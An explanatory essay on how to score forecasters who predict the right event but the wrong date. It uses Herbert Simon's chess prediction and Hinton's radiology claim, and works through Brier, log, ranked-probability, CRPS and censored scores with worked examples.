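# How to credit forecasters who are right in direction but wrong in timing

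## What it means to be right about what and wrong about when

A forecast usually claims both that an event will happen and that it will happen by some date. Some forecasters are right about the event but miss its date by years or decades, and anyone who wants to learn from track records has to decide how much credit they deserve. Economists and historians of technology have long faced this problem. It now matters in debates over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) too, because people who warn of catastrophe and people who dismiss the warnings both ask for trust long before anyone can tell whose judgment was better.

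In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave a lecture, written with his colleague Allen Newell, that made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. One was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". According to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*, the computer of that name beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

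In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Hans Berliner, a chess player who later wrote chess programs at Simon's university, was skeptical, and he was right about the ten years. In a memoir quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Berliner recalls reading about the program behind the prediction and laughing because nothing in its play came near even master level.

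Giving forecasters full credit whenever the event eventually happens encourages them to leave out the date. In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers told the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, in a letter that the Hoover Institution reproduces, that its bond purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". Four years later inflation was still low. For *Fed critics say 10 letter warning inflation still right* (2014), Bloomberg News interviewed nine of the signatories, and all who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and to "the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said: "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." He then predicted that core inflation would pass 2 percent at some time he could not name. An undated prediction like this comes true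 whenever inflation next rises high enough, even decades later and whatever the cause, and until then nobody can show it to be false.

Refusing all credit after a missed date is the opposite mistake, because it treats Simon the same as someone who in 1957 expected telepathy by 1967. Simon had looked at programs that could barely play chess and correctly concluded that machines would overtake the best humans. His lecture was a better guide than Berliner's laughter for a fifty-year plan, though a worse one for a ten-year plan.

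### The parts of a forecast

Simon's sentence about chess, read with the lecture around it, contains five separable parts. The direction claim is about what will happen or which way a quantity will move, in this case that computers will overtake humans at chess. The size is how far the change will go, here all the way to the world title. The timing claim is about when the event will come if it comes at all, and Simon gave it ten years. The mechanism is heuristic programs, which work by rules of thumb and which Simon thought could reproduce human problem solving. The condition is that the competition rules let a computer enter.

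By the 1967 deadline, the forecast was right about the direction of progress in computer chess but far off about its size. A program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had played credible chess in 1962, according to IBM, but even in the 1970s programs that won amateur tournaments played nowhere near grandmaster level. Computers reached the forecast level thirty years after the deadline, which made the forecast right about direction and size but wrong about the date.

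The mechanism is still open to argument. IBM credits brute force, with 200 million positions evaluated per second. Simon disagreed within months of the match. In their essay in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argue that most of Deep Blue's improvement since its 1996 loss to Kasparov must have come from better chess knowledge, because its speed had only doubled, which let it look ahead by a fraction of one extra move. This is a reasonable account of one year's gain, but it explains much less about where the machine's strength originally came from, and Simon was judging his own forecast. They also concede that the basic strategy was not meant to imitate a human. The forecast deserves perhaps half credit for the mechanism, which should be scored separately because a forecaster who was right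 for the wrong reasons gives little ground for trusting the next forecast.

Simon's condition that the rules not bar the machine doesn't excuse his forecast's failure in 1967, because no program was then strong enough for the rules to matter. A determined defender could say that the rules did later bar the machine from the title, since a rule that the international chess federation, FIDE, adopted in 1993 allows computers in human tournaments to receive only special computer prizes. If a ban had been the only obstacle, the forecast would have been neither right nor wrong, and the fair course would have been to leave it unscored.

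The parts of a forecast can also fail in other combinations. If a machine had won the title in 1967 by replaying a huge library of stored games, the forecast would have been right about the date but wrong about the mechanism.

### Early, late and never

Simon was early because the date he named came before the event. A forecaster is late when the event comes before the date he named. For example, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times in 1997 that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Google's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Se-dol 19 years later, in 2016. Other forecasters predict events that never happen.

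If an event happens before its predicted date, we know that day that the forecast was too late. If the date passes without the event, the forecaster may have been early or may have predicted something impossible, and the record looks the same in both cases until the event happens. Waiting helps to tell them apart, but slowly. Suppose an observer in 1967 thought it equally likely that a computer would never become chess champion and that one would, with a 5% chance in each year. After ten years without a computer champion, the observer should put the probability of "never" at 63%. After thirty such years the figure would be 82%, but the computer won in the thirtieth year.

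Separating what forecasters got right from when they expected it looks easier in hindsight than it was. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan wrote in his half of the 1997 essays that there was an inevitability about the human defeat, "whether the date was 1997 or 2007", but he had expected Kasparov to win that match quite easily.

A more recent case shows that whether a forecaster was right about direction depends on what exactly the claim was. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that the technology would do better than radiologists within five years, and then adding, "It might be 10 years". Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10%, the economist Christoph Herpfer said in *A decade after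 the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*.

Hinton has a case on image analysis. In September 2026 a team from Alibaba and a Chinese university hospital published a system that reads abdominal CT scans. On the scans of 300 patients, its average performance beat that of 23 of 26 radiologists, as 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports. The test covered only one kind of scan and left out the medical history and laboratory results that doctors normally use, but the result came within Hinton's looser deadline of ten years. His prediction about jobs has so far been wrong even in direction. Whether he was roughly on time,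 early, or predicting something that will never happen depends on which claim a scorer holds him to, and he chose the narrower claim after the broad one had failed. Narrowing a claim is one of several defences available to experts who miss a date.

### Probabilities and scores

Neither Simon nor Hinton attached a probability to his forecast, so nobody can say exactly how wrong either was. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reviewed forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that most of them also lacked probabilities. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if the forecaster claimed 50% confidence in each, but a poor one if the claim was 90%.

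A probability forecast states the forecaster's confidence as a number. Scoring it requires a resolution, which is the time and rule for deciding the answer. "Will a computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match under tournament time controls by the end of 1967?" is a deadline question, meaning it asks whether something will happen by a given date, and its resolution is easy to look up. Across many resolved questions, a scorer can check calibration, which is whether events the forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, because someone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything special about coins.

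Two common scores take in both calibration and knowledge. In each, lower is better. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 80% earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

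Log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

An 80% forecast gets a log score of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 6.9, on a scale with no maximum.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is *b* and reports *p* should expect a score of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* = *b*. Scoring the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because a person who believes 70% would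 expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Proper scores still penalize a missed date heavily. If Simon had given 90% to the 1967 question, his Brier score would have been 0.81 whether a computer won in January 1968, in 1997 or never. Scoring a probability distribution over dates, instead of a single deadline question, can separate those cases.

Researchers identify superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, by averaging such scores over many mostly short-range questions. The best-known source of superforecasters is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy. Being a superforecaster is therefore evidence of skill at forecasting months ahead. Averages from different subjects aren't comparable, because weather and sport are easier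 to forecast than rare disasters. A fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions, or at least a simple baseline such as an extrapolated trend.

### Why forecasts of AI risk are hard to score

Many forecasts about AI risk, meaning harm from advanced AI up to and including human extinction, look decades ahead, and testing them takes just as long. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored estimates, made in 1988 and 1997, of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and some companion questions about nuclear war run until 2097. Few people adjust their views today to improve a score that won't be computed for decades.

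Vague wording makes forecasts as hard to score as the wait does. Tetlock and colleagues describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Simon's other predictions, of an "important" new theorem and music of "considerable aesthetic value", fail this test. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. If that meant something like the internet, the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. "Human-level AI" and "loss of control" are just as open to interpretation, which a forecaster can use to look early, on time or late. By contrast, a scorer can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by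 2000 against the figure for that year and, if the level fell short, count how many years off the forecast was.

We may learn little from even a clear question with a known answer, because history happens only once. Suppose one forecaster sees a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another sees 0.1%. The first then gives a 78% chance of no catastrophe in 25 years, and the second gives 98%. If 25 years pass without one, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only about 1.25 to 1, although the two disagree tenfold about the annual risk. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their own results depended on the way events turned out by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage over generalists grew when the researchers assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war.

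Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. If it does survive, a forecaster who said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one who said 1% gets 0.0001, where lower is better, whatever the true danger was. The expected score therefore leaves out the term that would have rewarded a justified warning. What remains is *p*², where *p* is the forecast probability, and this is lowest at zero. The Brier score is then no longer a proper scoring rule for this question, since a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% and cares only about the score does best to report 0%.

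## Scoring a forecast of when something will happen

To tell a slightly early forecast from a hopelessly early one, a scorer needs more than one probability from the forecaster.

### From a date to a curve

Most people who forecast an event think it could happen in any of several years, some more likely than others. Adding up those probabilities year by year gives a cumulative curve, whose height at any date is the probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. If the forecaster sees a 10% chance each year as long as the event hasn't happened, the curve reaches 41% after five years, 65% after ten and 93% after 25.

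The answer to a deadline question is the height of this curve at one date. If several questions set different deadlines for the same event, the rise from one answer to the next is the probability that the event happens between those deadlines. The answers don't show the curve's shape between deadlines.

Comparing a forecaster's probabilities for different periods can also reveal beliefs the forecaster may not have intended. Tetlock and colleagues, whose experts judged risks over 5, 10 and 25 years, expected some people to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods, and gave 50%, 60% and 60% as an example. Taken literally, those answers leave no chance that the event first happens between years 10 and 25. Someone who gives 50% for the first five years and thinks the yearly risk is steady should say 75% for ten years and 97% for 25.

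### Adding up the deadlines

Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, each state the probability that some event will happen by the end of 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2045. Ruth expects it soon, while Omar doubts that it will happen by 2045. It happens in 2037, which settles all four questions. The answer is no for 2030 and 2035, and yes for 2040 and 2045.

| Deadline | Answer | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's Brier score | Omar's forecast | Omar's Brier score |
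| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | No | 50% | 0.2500 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 2035 | No | 90% | 0.8100 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 2040 | Yes | 97% | 0.0009 | 15% | 0.7225 |
| 2045 | Yes | 99% | 0.0001 | 30% | 0.4900 |
| Sum | | | 1.061 | | 1.215 |

Lower scores are better, so Ruth wins narrowly. But at the end of 2035, when two deadlines had passed without the event, the scores were 1.06 for Ruth and 0.003 for Omar. Anyone who checked then might well have stopped listening to Ruth.

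The sum in the last row is the ranked probability score. With *F*ₖ for the forecast probability that the event happens by deadline *k*, and *O*ₖ equal to 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if not, the formula is

Ranked probability score = Σₖ (*F*ₖ − *O*ₖ)²

The ranked probability score is a proper scoring rule because it is a sum of Brier scores, and a sum of proper scores is proper. ECMWF, the European weather centre, uses a skill score based on it to rank the teams in its AI Weather Quest.

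With a deadline at every instant instead of every five years, the sum becomes an integral, called the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS. If *F*(*t*) is the height of the curve at time *t* and the event happens at time *T*,

CRPS = ∫ *F*(*t*)² d*t* (from the start to *T*) + ∫ (1 − *F*(*t*))² d*t* (from *T* onward)

Staff at Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, describe the CRPS as the average Brier score over all the yes/no questions for which the curve implies a probability. The first integral is the penalty for expecting the event too soon, and the second is the penalty for expecting it too late. Nearly all of Ruth's penalty is for being early, and nearly all of Omar's is for being late.

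For a forecaster who names one date with certainty, the CRPS is the time between that date and the event, whether the date was too early or too late. If Simon had declared himself certain of a computer champion at the end of 1967, his score for a win in May 1997 would have been a little over 29 years. For a win in January 1968, his score would have been less than a month, whereas the single deadline question could not distinguish between the two misses.

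### Why two proper scores disagree

The log score reverses the result. The event fell in the five years after 2035. Ruth gave that interval 7%, because her curve rose from 90% to 97% over it, and Omar gave it 10%. Their log scores are −ln 0.07 = 2.66 and −ln 0.10 = 2.30, so Omar wins.

Both rules are proper, but the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. The ranked probability score penalizes probability placed near the actual date less than probability placed far from it. Ruth put 40% on the interval just before the right one, and Omar put 70% on dates after 2045 or on never. The log score treats these misplaced probabilities alike, while the ranked probability score penalizes Omar's 70% at both of the last two deadlines.

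Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give an example with hospital beds. One forecast is centred on 60 beds and spread widely, another is centred on 80 and is narrower, and the hospital turns out to need 190. The first forecast gets the better log score because its longer tail gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second does better on a distance-sensitive score because more of its probability lay close to 190. If the hospital had prepared for the level that each forecast gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded, it would have had 118 beds under the first and 128 under the second, so the second would have left it with a smaller shortage.

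Bracher and colleagues cite the statistician Robert Winkler for the view that local rules, like the log score, can suit inference better, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. That seems right for Ruth and Omar. Someone who trusted both equally in 2026 and wants to know whose view of the world the event supports should compare Ruth's 7% with Omar's 10% and lean towards Omar, by 59 to 41. Someone who needed a policy ready before the event would have had one in time under Ruth's forecast and probably not under Omar's, though with Ruth's they would have prepared several years too soon. Neither lead is large, and one event can't settle who is the better forecaster.

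The log score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who put 0% on what happened, which makes their average infinite regardless of their other scores. The US influenza forecasting contests capped the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the cap makes the score improper. The CRPS needs no cap over a fixed period, though they concede that it may seem to penalize a complete miss too lightly.

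### How the deadlines decide the winner

Ruth's win under the ranked probability score depends on which deadlines the organisers happened to choose. Without the 2045 question, Omar's total falls to 0.725 while Ruth's stays at 1.061, so Omar wins. If the organisers keep 2045 and add a question about 2033, to which Ruth says 75% and Omar 4%, Ruth's total rises to 1.62 while Omar's stays at about 1.22, and Omar wins again. Extra deadlines before the event tend to raise Ruth's total more, while extra deadlines after it tend to raise Omar's more.

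These changes don't affect the log score, because none of them changes the interval from 2035 to 2040. Removing the 2035 deadline widens the interval containing the event to the ten years from 2030 to 2040. Ruth gave those years 47% and Omar gave them 13%, so Ruth now has the better log score.

The CRPS removes the need to choose individual deadlines, but it still needs a final cut-off. If the two curves run in straight lines between the stated points, starting from zero at the end of 2026, and the event comes at the end of 2037, the CRPS up to 2045 is 4.5 years for Ruth and 5.4 for Omar. Up to 2040 it is 4.5 for Ruth and 2.3 for Omar. Ruth's score becomes the better (lower) one when the cut-off passes roughly the middle of 2044. Removing the cut-off doesn't help, because anyone who gives even a 1% chance to "never" then gets an infinite score once the event happens. Their curve stays at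 least one percentage point below 100% forever, so the small yearly penalties add up without limit.

A seven-year miss seems worse in a forecast about the next four years than in one about the next forty, so a scorer may prefer to measure time on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 2 years to 4 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20. On this scale, measured from 2026 with the same straight lines and the same cut-off in 2045, Ruth scores 0.67 and Omar scores 0.38, so Omar is well ahead. The choice of scale also affects the scoring of real forecasts. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues found that moving the CRPS to a logarithmic scale changed the ranking of epidemic models.

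All of these versions are proper as long as the organisers fix them in advance, so the choice between them should probably depend on how the forecast will be used. If a government must decide in 2030 and again in 2035 whether to spend money on preparation, questions about those years should get the most weight. A scorer who picks the deadlines after the event can usually make either forecaster look better.

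### Scoring before the event

In 2035, people know only that the event hasn't happened yet. They don't know when it will happen, or if it ever will. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They call such data right-censored, because they know only that the survivors will die sometime after the last observation.

Throwing the surviving patients out would make the treatment look deadly, so the standard method counts them for what they do show. Let *S*(*t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*) be the forecast probability that the event has not happened by time *t*, and let *f*(*t*) be the probability density at *t*, which is the steepness of the cumulative curve. The survival likelihood is *f*(*t*) for an event seen at time *t*, and *S*(*c*) for an event that has not happened when observation stops at time *c*. Taking minus the logarithm turns it into a score:

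Censored log score = −ln *f*(*t*) if the event happened at *t*, or −ln *S*(*c*) if it had not happened by *c*

When forecasts come in intervals, the probability of the interval replaces *f*(*t*). *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt et al., 2021) proves that this score is proper. Ruth's and Omar's running scores look like this.

| When scored | Ruth, Brier sum | Omar, Brier sum | Ruth, log score | Omar, log score |
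| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2030 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| End of 2035 | 1.06 | 0.003 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| After the event | 1.061 | 1.215 | 2.66 | 2.30 |

At the end of 2035, Omar leads on the log score by the equivalent of 9.5 to 1 odds, because he had given 95% to no event by then and Ruth had given 10%. The event cuts his lead to 1.4 to 1. Ruth had put seven of her remaining 10 percentage points on the next five years, so given no event by the end of 2035, her forecast implied a 70% chance of the event by 2040, while Omar's implied about 11%. Ruth therefore outscores Omar by more than 6 to 1 over those five years, but doesn't make up everything she lost earlier.

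Until the event happens, interim scores favour forecasters who say it won't happen yet. Each deadline that passes without the event adds a penalty of *p*², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by then. The same one-sided penalty distorts the scores of extinction forecasts. The censored log score is −ln *S*(*c*), where *S*(*c*) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event not happening by the scoring date *c*, and it is lowest when *S*(*c*) is 1. Someone who declares the event impossible therefore has a perfect score under both rules until it happens.

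A proper score doesn't reward understatement on average, but it can seem to when only pending events are counted. Suppose Ruth's curve is exactly right for 100 separate events, and 90 of them have happened by the end of 2035. Over all 100, the average Brier sum for the first two deadlines is 0.34 for Ruth and 1.29 for Omar, where lower is better. Omar still beats Ruth on each of the ten pending events, so a table that covers only those events puts him first. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call a closely related problem the "forecaster's dilemma". If outcomes are noisy, critics who pick cases by their outcome, such as only the years with a financial crisis, are bound to discredit skilful forecasters. Forecasters with many predictions can avoid the problem by having all of them scored on the same day, whatever has happened, but this doesn't help a forecaster whose one big prediction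 is still pending.

Even a fair interim score doesn't measure the later part of the curve. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method, which is to cut the forecast off at the same point as the data and score what remains. In 2035, Omar's forecast becomes 2% by 2030, 3% between 2030 and 2035, and 95% for "later or never". A third forecaster who agreed with Omar up to 2035 but gave the event a 95% chance of happening by 2040 would have the same interim score. The two disagree sharply about 2035 to 2040, but the record so far gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

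*Countdown Regression* (Avati and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version of the CRPS for censored data and presented it as proper, but Rindt and colleagues later showed that it is not. If the event happens before observation stops, this version scores the forecast at every date after the event, including dates after the stopping date. If the event hasn't happened when observation stops, it ignores dates after the stopping date. Those dates therefore count only when the event has already happened, so forecasters get the best score by saying it is certain to have happened by then. Jonkers and colleagues avoid this by ending the integral at the stopping date in both cases.

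Ruth's victory could rest on the same mistake. Suppose the organisers would have stopped waiting in 2040 if nothing had happened by then, but counted the 2045 question because the event came in 2037. The 2045 question would then have counted only if its answer was "yes", so Omar, who believed the probability was 30%, would have done best to say 100%. The fair comparison under that plan stops at 2040, where Omar leads. Ruth's win at 1.061 to 1.215 stands only if the organisers were prepared to wait until 2045.

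The reason observation stops also matters. Jonkers and colleagues assume that, given what is known about a case, the stopping time provides no further information about when the event would have happened. A forecasting tournament breaks that assumption if its sponsors withdraw because the technology it asks about has stalled. A critic also breaks it by waiting until a well-known prediction looks bad before judging it.

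Questions that can close early create a bias in the opposite direction. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end, so "yes" is overrepresented among long questions that have already closed. Forecasters can also exploit this bias on sites that average scores over the days a question stays open. If a question runs for up to two years, a forecaster might believe there is a 50% chance that the event happens at the end of the first year and no chance after that. An honest forecast of 50% in the first year, followed by 0% if nothing happens, has an expected average Brier score of 0.188. Forecasting 67% in the first year improves the expected score to 0.167, because the first-year forecast determines the whole score if the event happens but is averaged with a perfect second year if it doesn't.

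Metaculus closes the gap by averaging scores over the whole scheduled period and entering zero, a neutral score there, for the time after an early answer. Good Judgment Open, the site that grew out of Tetlock's project, leaves the gap open. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it averages daily Brier scores over the days with an active forecast, and its "before" questions generally close as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) pointed out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the site's scoring rule was not proper.

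### Credit for near misses

A score that ignores how close a forecast came can rank a near miss below a forecast that missed the event entirely. Weather forecasters call one form of this the double penalty. Suppose a model predicts rain between two and three in the afternoon, and the rain falls between three and four. Checked hour by hour, this forecast has two errors, a false alarm at two and a miss at three. A model that predicted a dry day has only one error and gets the better score, although the first model would have been more useful to someone planning a picnic. The same thing happens on a map when a storm passes one town over from where it was forecast, and it happens more often on finer grids.

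Meteorologists respond with neighbourhood verification, which compares the forecast with the observations over a window instead of point by point. If a four-hour window covers both the forecast rain and the real rain, each has one wet hour in four, so they agree perfectly. Widening the window shows how large a timing error a user must tolerate for the forecast to be useful. The method could also be applied to dates, with a window of years instead of hours. It would fairly describe Simon's forecast as useful to someone who could tolerate a thirty-year error.

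Good Judgment Open had the same problem with questions that ask which of several date ranges an event will fall in. Under its usual Brier score, a forecaster who is off by one range scores no better than one who is off by five, so the site adopted a special rule for questions with ordered answers.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) chose a tolerance window. In its FluSight contests, teams forecast the course of the influenza season, including the week in which it would start and the week in which it would peak. The contests used a variant of the log score that also counted the probability on neighbouring weeks. If the season peaked in week 10, as McGowan and colleagues explain in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, the score added up the probabilities a team had given to weeks 9, 10 and 11 before taking the logarithm.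 In general, with *p*ᵧ for the probability on the actual week *y* and a tolerance of *d* weeks on either side,

Multibin log score = −ln(*p*ᵧ₋*d* + … + *p*ᵧ + … + *p*ᵧ₊*d*)

The contests left out the minus sign, so that higher was better. With it, lower is better, as with the other scores here.

The statistician Johannes Bracher objected in a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this rule is improper. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives an example. A forecaster is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. If she reports one third for each and the peak comes in week 4, the window includes all of her probability and she gets a perfect score of 0. If it comes in week 3 or 5, the window includes only two thirds, and she scores −ln(2/3) = 0.41. Her expected score is 0.27. If she instead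 claims to be certain of week 4, the window includes week 4 whichever of the three weeks is the peak, so she always scores 0. Claiming a certainty she doesn't have therefore can't worsen her score and will probably improve it.

The rule can also reward a forecaster for favoring a week she thinks unlikely. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster gives 60% to week 2, 20% to week 3 and the rest to the three weeks after that. She gets her best expected score by reporting 91% for week 3, because that week falls within the scoring window if the peak comes in week 2, 3 or 4. Readers of her report would think the peak will almost certainly come in week 3, although she gives that week only a 20% chance.

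Bracher then used the real 2016/17 forecasts of a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory to compute what the team should have submitted to get the best expected score. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven quantities in the contest. The average score improved from 0.39 to 0.33 for the starting week and from 0.48 to 0.43 for the peak week. Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the contest on purpose, but noted that teams routinely tune their models to whatever score the organisers use, so they could drift towards distorted forecasts without noticing.

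Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the windowed score in a large comparison of influenza models, had themselves said that it was improper, but defended it as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance". A health official can undo the logarithm to get the probability that the team gave to being close enough. The window also makes the score less sensitive to later corrections to the data. Their published reply to Bracher is titled *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*. They had a point about communication, but ranking teams by a score also affects the forecasts they submit, and an easily read measure of distorted forecasts isn't much use to an official.

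From the 2019/20 season, the CDC dropped the window and scored FluSight forecasts with the ordinary log score, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* links the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. When the contests moved on to hospital admissions, the organisers adopted the weighted interval score, as Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. This score approximates the CRPS, so it again gives some credit to forecasts that come close, and unlike the windowed score, it is proper.

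Judging old predictions with a window still biases the ranking, even though Simon could not have misreported his beliefs to suit a rule that nobody had yet invented. If two people had forecast the influenza peak, one honestly unsure between three weeks and the other wrongly certain of the middle one, the window would rank the overconfident forecaster first. It can also change the winner in closer cases. Allowing one five-year interval on either side gives Ruth credit for 49% and Omar for 28%, which puts Ruth ahead, although Omar leads on the log score. Bracher advised ranking forecasters with a proper score and publishing the more readable measure beside it.

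## Separating credit for direction from credit for timing

The log score splits exactly into a score for whether the event happens and a score for when it happens, so evaluators can penalize a wrong date less without using a tolerance window.

Choose a last date after the event. The probability a forecaster gave to the interval in which the event fell equals the probability that it happens by the last date, times the probability of that interval given that it happens by then. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

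−ln P(interval) = −ln P(by last date) − ln P(interval, given that it happens by last date)

The term for the last date scores the direction claim, and the term for the interval scores the timing claim. The event Ruth and Omar forecast came between 2035 and 2040, and the last date was 2045. Their scores are split below.

| What the probability is for | Ruth | Omar | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
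| Direction: the event happens by 2045 | 99% | 30% | Ruth, 3.3 to 1 |
| Timing: it falls in 2035–2040, given that it happens by 2045 | 7.1% | 33.3% | Omar, 4.7 to 1 |
| Both together | 7% | 10% | Omar, 1.4 to 1 |

Ruth's log scores are 0.01 for direction and 2.65 for timing, and Omar's are 1.20 and 1.10. Omar thought the event unlikely, but he put a third of the probability he gave it on the right five years. Ruth put 90 of her 99 percentage points on earlier dates.

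A scorer who cares more about direction can count the timing term at half weight. Ruth then scores 1.33 and Omar 1.75, so Ruth wins, as she does at any weight below about 77%. The weighted score is still proper, because a forecaster chooses the probability of the event separately from the spread of dates, and each has its own proper score, so misreporting either one only makes that part worse. The influenza contests allowed similar leniency about dates, but they used a window that gave forecasters a reason to misreport. To give partial credit for near misses, the scorer can replace the timing term with a CRPS over the dates, again given that the event happens. As with the deadlines, the organisers have to fix the weight in advance.

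The split between direction and timing depends on the last date. With 2040 instead of 2045, Ruth leads on direction by 6.5 to 1 and Omar leads on timing by 9.2 to 1, but the total doesn't change. Omar's poor direction score also reflects only his doubt that the event would come by 2045. If he had given it a 90% chance of happening eventually, and Ruth had stayed at 99%, they would have been nearly level on whether it would ever happen and would have disagreed mainly about the date.

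If 2045 had passed without the event, there would have been no date to score. Omar would have led by 70 to 1 on direction alone, because he had given that result 70% and Ruth had given it 1%.

### Asking whether before asking when

A single deadline question can't distinguish a forecaster who thinks an event is impossible from one who thinks it is slow, but two questions in sequence can. Forecasters first give the probability that the event will ever happen. Then, assuming it will, they give the dates by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.

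Suppose one person gives an event an 80% chance of ever happening and, assuming it does, a 10% chance that it happens by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 8%, 40% and 72%. Another person gives the event a 40% chance of ever happening and is sure that it will come by 2050 if it comes at all. Both would answer 40% to a question about 2050, which would hide their disagreement about what happens afterwards. Asking Herbert Simon and Hans Berliner in 1957 both whether and when a computer would become chess champion would have shown whether Berliner was laughing at the idea itself or only at the ten-year deadline.

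A question about whether an event will "ever" happen can never resolve to "no", so organisers should replace "ever" with a distant last date, such as 2150. They should also avoid dividing the event into many detailed scenarios. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when Philip Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1. When they split the question into branches for election results, referendums and recessions, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. Dividing by date is safer if the form makes the probabilities for the dates add up to 100%.

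"Timing" can also mean how early a forecaster made a prediction. Murmann and Beisemann object that the Brier scores used in forecasting tournaments do not account for this, because they take a simple average of the errors over the days a question is open. Someone who gave a computer champion a 90% chance in 1957 does seem to deserve more credit than someone who did so in 1996. The simplest way to give that extra credit is to compare each forecast with what an informed person would have said at the time.

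### What a direction claim has to risk

That comparison forecast is a baseline, and a direction claim earns credit only if it beats a baseline it could have lost to. On the log score, the credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the baseline's. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 99% earns 0.04 when the baseline was 95% and 1.60 when it was 20%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add only 0.009 to either figure if the event happens but lower the score by 2.3 if it doesn't, an asymmetry Metaculus points out to its users.

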